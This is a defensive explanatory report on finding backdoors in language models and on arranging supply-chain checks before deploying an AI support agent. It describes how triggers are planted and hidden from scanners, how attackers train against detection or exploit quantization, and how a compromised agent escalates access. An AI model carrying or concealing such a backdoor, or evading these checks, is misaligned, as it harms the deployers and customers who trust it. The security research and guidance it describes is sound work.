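Hughes and colleagues assumed a tester who knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. Three methods that search for a trigger using the model's gradients (which show how small changes to the input affect the output) never found the planted one. They kept finding jailbreaks, which are pieces of text that get a model past its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

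A simple look-up did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves, so the experiment measures only how well the look-up ranks a trigger that is already on the list.

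The difference may not matter much for a single-token trigger, because a tester could try every token in the vocabulary, though even that takes millions of runs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token triggers, and each would need its own set of prompts.

Some of the triggers' first-place rankings also mean little. In one Qwen model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also flipped the label. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. The researchers conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, but they note that a model almost anything can jailbreak is suspicious in itself. A team could reject such a model without learning its trigger.

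Triggers based on meaning are harder to search for but sometimes easier to activate by accident. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to phrases for Joe Biden, and it also responded to phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama in up to 97% of cases. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the situation that triggers a known bad action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

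### Reading activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise a pattern in a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. Soon after *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic found that simple probes could accurately detect when the models from that paper were about to misbehave. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that trigger the backdoor, which a tester rarely has before deployment.

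A signal that detects a trigger may also have little effect on the behaviour that follows. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when given a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders to break the models' activations down into separate, more interpretable features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but disabling them rarely stopped the change of language. Features elsewhere in the model controlled that change. Disabling a feature that reliably detects the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

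Internal measurements can help sort real triggers from jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input affects the link between a model's weights and its tendency to refuse. They call this quantity σ₁ and compute the ratio

ρ = σ₁ with the candidate text / σ₁ without it

A planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, so the ratio ρ falls. Selecting only candidates with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all planted triggers. The tester still has to supply the list of candidates.

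### Analysing the weights alone

A tester might be able to find a trigger without running the model, in which case its rarity wouldn't matter. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

An attacker who knows the statistic can train against it. Khilar tried this on eight models and found that the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, but no longer in the combined ranking. A tester who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know which place's ranking to use.

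*Lazare, veni foras* reports that language models could identify its edited models when given the full weights and allowed to run them, even without a clean copy for comparison. The paper then derives five measurable features of the weights from this analysis. These features measure patterns that this attack creates, so they may well miss a backdoor made another way.

### Comparing with a trusted base model

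Most models on a registry are fine-tuned from a well-known base model, so a tester can often subtract the base model's weights and study the difference. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) automates this for a Gemma model with 270 million weights. A script finds the tokens that the fine-tuning affects most and lists them on one page. A language model then reads the page and a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do, and looks for security-relevant changes that the description doesn't explain.

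The backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to a different host. When Bulut removed the rows that revealed this, or changed the description to permit it, the reviewer flagged at most one of 47 cases, so its alarms seem to have been based on the evidence. But Bulut couldn't show that the reviewer did better than a short script reading the same page. The reviewer found more backdoors when it also read the results of a low-compute test that runs the model. It found none in LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons for fine-tuning. This is a serious gap because many publishers distribute their work as adapters.

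Comparing how two models process the same text can also help. In the Harry Potter experiment, a score based on this comparison ranked the one relevant output second among the 512. The outputs ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so a reviewer would have to recognise the useful one.

An attacker can try to make comparison with the original model uninformative. Hughes and colleagues trained some backdoored models to match the original's internal activity on clean prompts. This training mostly kept backdoors from forming when they were meant to disable refusals. Backdoors that made answers negative still fired on about 68% of prompts with the trigger and 3% of prompts without it. These figures exclude a larger model that the training ruined.

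The approach also can't find anything that both models share. If Northlake fine-tuned a base model that already had a backdoor, subtracting the weights would remove the evidence.

### A theorem on undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice, given standard cryptographic assumptions. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount.

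"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" (Goldwasser et al., 2022) defines undetectability by comparing two classifiers that answer +1 or −1. Honest training produces h, while the attacker's training produces h′ and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input x into an input x′ for which h′ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h′ from h, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the model's size.

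An attacker can backdoor any classifier by adding a check for a digital signature, so that an input containing a valid signature flips the answer. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find a single input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It covers testers who can query the model, but the construction isn't designed to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights.

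The other construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network that computes

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Honest training picks the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and then learns only the wᵢ. The attacker picks the gᵢ so that adding the secret key to x shifts every angle by about half a turn. Each cosine then changes sign, so the sum changes sign and the answer flips. To distinguish these gᵢ from truly random ones, a tester would have to solve a problem at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A similar construction for another one-layer network is based on a different hard problem, sparse PCA.

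Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under these assumptions. This is right if it means that no efficient test can catch every backdoor, but the scanners above still caught many. The construction that is undetectable even to someone who can read the weights covers networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights stays random. Developers train all the layers of a language model, and the researchers left open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. They also suspected that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable.

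In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that if a trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, the training process must have learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can therefore learn it by running the same process. The attacker can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

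This is of limited help to the support company, which would need examples labelled as triggering or not. It would have these after an attack, but probably not before deployment. Kaneko's result also concerns working out the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly.

A team can also try to neutralise a backdoor that it can't find. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's outputs, so that a tiny change to the input no longer matters. This works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it.

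#### The 2026 lattice results

In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems, which raises the question of whether the theorem's assumption still holds. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, the attack exploits the algebraic structure of module lattices. Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream systems based on either kind of lattice. CIRG says other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical basis for cryptography based on unstructured lattices. Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the new algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography.

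The theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have any such structure, so the attack doesn't appear to weaken its assumption. This is an inference from the kinds of lattice involved, since CIRG was assessing encryption standards, not backdoors. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) presents a second quantum algorithm, which solves a problem related to the one in the theorem. Its author explains that the algorithm isn't an attack on the standard lattice problem, because it needs far more input data than the known conversions supply.

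The signature construction can use any one-way function, so it would still work even if lattice cryptography were completely broken. Such a break also wouldn't give a team a practical way to scan a language model.

### Testing the form that will run

The support company may test Northlake's full-precision weights and then deploy a quantized version, in which the weights are rounded to fewer distinct values. If those values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. An attacker can therefore choose exact weights that behave well before rounding and badly afterwards. Researchers at ETH Zurich demonstrated this in 2024 with models that seemed harmless at full precision but wrote vulnerable code once quantized. Rounding could also weaken a backdoor, so testing one version reveals fairly little about the other.

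Adapters and merged models raise the same issue, because combining weights creates an untested model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists both as ways for a backdoor to enter, and warns that a backdoor may survive later fine-tuning or conversion. The team should therefore finish all merging and quantizing before testing the model, and record the hash of the tested version. If the team later switches from an 8-bit to a 4-bit version, it has to repeat the tests.

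Some scanners can't read quantized files, and Microsoft's needs access to the model's attention patterns. The team can work around these limits by expanding the quantized weights back into an ordinary number format. This keeps the rounded values, so the scanner examines nearly the same model that will run. Scanning Northlake's original weights would be easier but would miss any backdoor that appears only after rounding.

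The behaviour tests should use the real runtime, with the same chat template, system prompt and tools as the deployed agent. The same backdoor may produce only odd text in a chat window but delete files when the agent can run commands. A test without tools could miss a backdoor that activates only when the model is about to call a tool. The support company can give the agent sandboxed copies of its tools, with fake customer records and keys that grant no access, and record every call the agent makes.

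## Arranging the checks before deployment

The support company could run every check described so far and still harm itself by running them in the wrong order, because some checks open or execute the file they examine. A safer pipeline begins with gates that only compare names, dates and hashes. It opens files later, on a machine that holds no credentials or sensitive data, and grants production credentials last.

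### Eight gates

| Gate | What it blocks | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Internal mirror | Downloads straight from public registries | Anything the team has copied into the mirror |
| Pinned hashes | New releases, and files changed since the team recorded them | A file that was already malicious when the team recorded it |
| Cooldown | Malware that someone finds within a few days | Malware that nobody has found yet |
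| Signature and provenance check | Files from the wrong signer, repository or workflow | Malicious files from the right workflow |
| File and package scans | Forbidden formats, known malware and suspicious code | New or well-disguised code, and backdoors in weights |
| Behavioural tests | Bad answers and tool calls that the tests provoke | Backdoors whose trigger the tests don't contain |
| Approval | Unexplained changes and unresolved warnings | Anything the other gates failed to report |
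| Gradual release | The spread of faults that show up early | Rare triggers, and theft from the first machines |

The internal mirror is a registry that the company runs. Runners fetch packages, models and skills from it and can't reach the public registries. When a new release of the agent framework appears, an intake job copies it into a quarantine area of the mirror and records its hash without opening it. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) similarly recommends that organisations test outside data on dedicated isolated systems before moving it to internal ones.

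The release stays in quarantine for a three-day cooldown. The signature check and the scans can run on Monday and again on Thursday, when newer advisories and scanner rules may catch something the first run missed. These checks add only minutes to the wait. If the release passes, the mirror moves that exact file to its approved area and the team adds its hash to the lock file. An urgent security fix can skip the cooldown but must still pass the other gates.

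The build job then assembles the container image from approved files only, and the team tests the image as it will run. The reviewer approves the image by its hash, and the deployment job rejects any image with a different hash. If the reviewer approved a tag such as `latest` instead, an attacker could point the tag to a different image between approval and deployment.

During the gradual release, the agent might first draft replies for staff to send, then answer 5% of tickets, and later all of them. At 10,000 tickets a day, a fault that appears on the first day of the 5% stage affects about 500 tickets. Malware that steals credentials only has to run once, so the first stage should use its own keys with limited access.

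### Scanning without secrets

LiteLLM blames the March theft through Trivy partly on a shared environment that gave every step of its pipeline access to the release credentials. The company decided to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments.

The support company could arrange its scans like this:

1. A download job fetches the artifact into quarantine. It has network access but never installs or opens the file.
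2. A scan job starts on a new machine with a read-only copy of the artifact, no credentials and no network. The scanner and its rules also come from the mirror, pinned by hash.
3. If a check has to install the package or load the model, it does so on another throwaway machine, where fake network services record every request and forward nothing.
4. Each machine writes a short report and shuts down.
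5. A separate job reads the reports and decides whether the artifact moves on. It executes nothing from them.

With this arrangement, neither a malicious package nor a malicious scanner has access to anything worth stealing. A compromised scanner could still report that every file is clean. The team can catch crude tampering of this kind by adding a harmless test file that any working scanner should flag, and rejecting the whole run if the scanner reports that file as clean.

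### How much three checks add

If three checks each miss 20% of malicious artifacts and their misses are independent, 0.8% of those artifacts (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three, or 8 in 1,000. If the checks all miss the same artifacts, 200 in 1,000 get through, the same number as with a single check.

Real checks usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose a share b of attacks is invisible to all three checks, and each check independently misses a share m of the rest. Each check then misses b + (1 − b)m in total, and b + (1 − b)m³ gets past all of them. With each check's total held at 20%, the results are:

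| Attacks invisible to all three (b) | Attacks that get past all three |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 20% |

If the checks share a blind spot of 1%, twice as many attacks get through. Beyond that, the blind spot accounts for nearly all of them, and adding more checks of the same kind hardly helps.

Some pairs of scanners miss malicious packages almost independently of each other. Guo and colleagues collected 6,420 malicious npm packages. GuardDog's rules matched nothing in 10.08% of them, and those of OSSGadget, another static scanner, matched nothing in 8.44%. If these misses were independent, both scanners would miss 0.85% of the packages. They actually both missed 1.06%, or 68 packages. This result may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers used the same two scanners to build the collection. Combinations of tools that read only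 code files do much worse, because all of these tools miss attacks in other files.

Scanners that rely on similar denylists fail together because a function that one developer hasn't thought of is probably missing from the other's list too. The malicious models that Pradhan and colleagues made, for example, got past both PickleScan and ModelScan. Qin and colleagues found a part of the pickle format that existing model scanners didn't track. Even scanners with different methods can share a gap. Kellas and colleagues made a test file that writes to disk through a function missing from ModelScan's denylist. ModelTracer, which monitors what a model does, also passed the file because its rules don't count writing a file as malicious.

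Scanners for agent skills have the opposite problem, since they hardly ever agree. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, compared three of them on 67,453 skills. Only one scanner had flagged 81.9% of the flagged skills, and all three flagged just 0.69% of the total. This doesn't make them three independent layers, because they look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that the marketplace judged malicious, while SkillSpector, which reads a skill's instructions for risky permissions and behaviour, flagged 14. Against malware bundled with a skill, then, SkillSpector is barely a layer at all. (The marketplace's verdicts came from a language model that had seen the scanners' results, so they aren't an independent standard.)

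A team should therefore multiply miss rates only across checks that can detect the kind of attack in question. It should also test what each new scanner adds. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) compared the risks that several scanners reported in 386 marketplace skills, and one scanner reported no type of risk that the others hadn't.

### When to block and when to warn

To benefit from layered checks, a pipeline has to stop when any one of them raises an alarm, which also increases false alarms. If three scanners each wrongly flag 5% of harmless updates, independently, together they flag 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. For a team with 40 updates a week, that is nearly six false alarms. Stopping only when all three scanners agree removes almost all of these, but if each scanner independently catches 80% of malware, the pipeline catches only 0.8³, or 51%.

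*MalSkillBench* (2026) shows how severe the trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms can be. Two package scanners caught 97.3% and 99.5% of malicious skills but also flagged most of the harmless ones (3,587 and 3,858). When a package scanner and a prompt-injection detector both had to flag a skill, some pairs raised no false alarms, but those pairs caught at most 5% of the malicious skills. Each tool checked either the skill's code or its instructions, but not both.

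A gate can safely block whenever a check establishes a plain fact, such as that the hash differs, the signer isn't the expected one, or the file is a pickle. It should also block when a scan skipped the file or hasn't finished. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models (2025)* reports that scanners on Hugging Face labelled some malicious test files "not a pickle" or "not a model". A pipeline that treats such a label as a pass accepts a file the scanner never examined.

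Suspicion is harder to handle. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, L the loss from letting the attack through and C the cost of stopping a harmless update, then stopping is cheaper when

p > C / (C + L)

If a delay costs $500 and a break-in costs $500,000, blocking a release is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is correct is above about 0.1%. Even the noisiest detector in Montaruli and colleagues' PyPI test had a precision of 2.1%, well above that threshold, although its alarms about the well-known packages a company uses would be correct less often. Stopping an update costs little because the old version keeps running. The support company should therefore probably hold any release with an unexplained startup hook until someone has reviewed it. A warning is enough for a problem that can't do harm before it is reviewed, such as a minor vulnerability in a feature the agent doesn't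 use.

The formula does not account for how false alarms affect reviewers. At 2.1% precision, a reviewer sees about 47 false alarms for every real one, and Koc and colleagues cite research in which engineers routinely ignored or suppressed warnings. A reviewer who approves everything has in effect disabled the gate without telling the rest of the team. The marketplace that Koc and colleagues studied labelled 25,504 skills "suspicious", or 38% of the total. That is far too many to block and probably too many to read, although a team that wants only four skills can read all of them.

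### Exceptions with an end date

Suppose the company needs a speech model that exists only as a pickle file. Someone turns off PyTorch's restricted loader for it and plans to convert the model later. If nobody converts it, the setting stays in the script, and a year later it applies to a different model that nobody has reviewed.

An exception should identify one file by its hash and state which check it waives, why, who approved it and when it expires. Once it expires, after 30 days for example, the next build fails unless the team has converted the model or someone has renewed the exception. A reminder a week earlier makes the failure less likely to interrupt an urgent fix. Expiry should block new builds but not affect the running service.

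*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, applies the same idea to agents' permissions. It tells organisations not to let agents delegate rights without explicit expiry timers and a record of who granted what. It also warns that an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision if the system checks permissions only at startup.

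### After approval

A reviewer can judge a release only by what is known that day. An advisory can appear weeks after a fix, as it did for Transformers, and a pipeline that runs checks only at build time will miss it. The company needs a list of the packages, models and skills in every deployed image, with their hashes. It can check this list against new advisories every night, which takes seconds, and rescan the files whenever a scanner gets new rules.

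Skills and tools can also change after approval. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, which found that developers could change the software behind a skill after it was approved. An agent skill has the same weakness if its instructions tell the agent to fetch a web page and follow it, because the hash of the skill's folder doesn't cover that page. The company can copy the page into the mirror and point the skill at the copy, or reject the skill. For remote tool servers, the agent's software can record the hash of each tool's description at approval and suspend the tool if the description changes. This check won't detect a change in what the server does with the data it receives.

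When a problem turns up, the team has to return to an earlier version quickly. It should keep the last few images with the matching model, chat template and skills, each identified by its hash, because a template from one version can break another. The previous version isn't always safe. A team that discovered malware in Agent Framework 1.26.2 and rolled back to 1.26.1 would have installed the attacker's other release. Rolling back doesn't recover stolen keys or recall emails already sent.

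Limits on the running agent reduce the damage from whatever the gates missed. The joint agentic guidance gives an example very similar to the support company's. In it, an organisation's ticket agent includes a third-party scheduling component that gets broad access at startup. An attacker compromises the component, uses the agent's stored permissions to reach account-management functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

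The support company could instead give its agent a key that opens only the ticket it is working on and the account of the customer who wrote it. A person would approve refunds. The agent's machine could contact only the ticket system and the model server, so a stealer like November's couldn't reach webhook.site. The guidance also recommends denying agents write access to logs, so a compromised agent can't erase the evidence.

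### Official guidance

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is a voluntary profile published by the US standards agency NIST in July 2024. It gives high priority to verifying the integrity, provenance and security of any acquired model before use, and to scanning it for malicious content. It also recommends frequent rescanning and written criteria for when to stop using a model or return to an earlier version. It suggests considering human approval of security checks above a risk threshold. NIST presents the profile as a starting point, not a checklist, and it does not cover deployment or operation, so a team needs other guidance for the final checks.

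Agencies from eight countries, including NCSC-NZ, issued the supply-chain guidance on 6 March 2026. They advise organisations to keep a registry of specific model versions they have tested and approved, and to test each new version before use. They recommend model scanners but admit that the effectiveness of such tools "can be hard to verify".

The agentic guidance followed on 1 May, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026). It adds an allowlist of tools and versions, isolation, and a phased release that gradually gives the agent more access and autonomy. It also says organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already run agents that read customers' account details, which arguably falls outside that limit.

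### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. An incident counts as severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code in the product or in a user's systems, so an injected dependency in a shipped product would normally qualify.

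| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Notification with an initial assessment | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report on an exploited vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the notification |

Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's non-binding guidance of 27 July, a manufacturer becomes aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. If the support company sold its agent as software and confirmed at 9 a.m. on 18 November that a shipped version contained the Agent Framework stealer, its early warning was due by 9 a.m. on the 19th. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The reporting duty covers products already on the market. A company without a list of what each version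 contains would struggle to answer the questions that follow the early warning.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act places the reporting duty on manufacturers. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds organisations that support open-source projects, to the extent that they take part in development. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) states that "all entities" must now report, which is too broad. If the support company only uses the agent to answer its own customers, the duty probably falls on the makers of its software.

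Most of the act's other obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to exercise due diligence so that third-party components, including free open-source ones, don't compromise their products. The article that sets this duty doesn't specify which checks it requires. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### What organisations do

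There seems to be no public count of companies that run a sequence of gates like this one, but evidence about the individual gates suggests that few do. Many LiteLLM installs in March took whatever version was newest, and few of the projects Tanaka and colleagues studied had adopted a cooldown.

Some agents bypass the gates. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of enterprises had AI agents in their systems that they hadn't known about. The security company Token Security commissioned the survey and has an interest in a high number. But even a much lower number would mean that many agents reach production without approval.

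Awareness of the law is also low. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) quotes a survey by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act, up from the year before.
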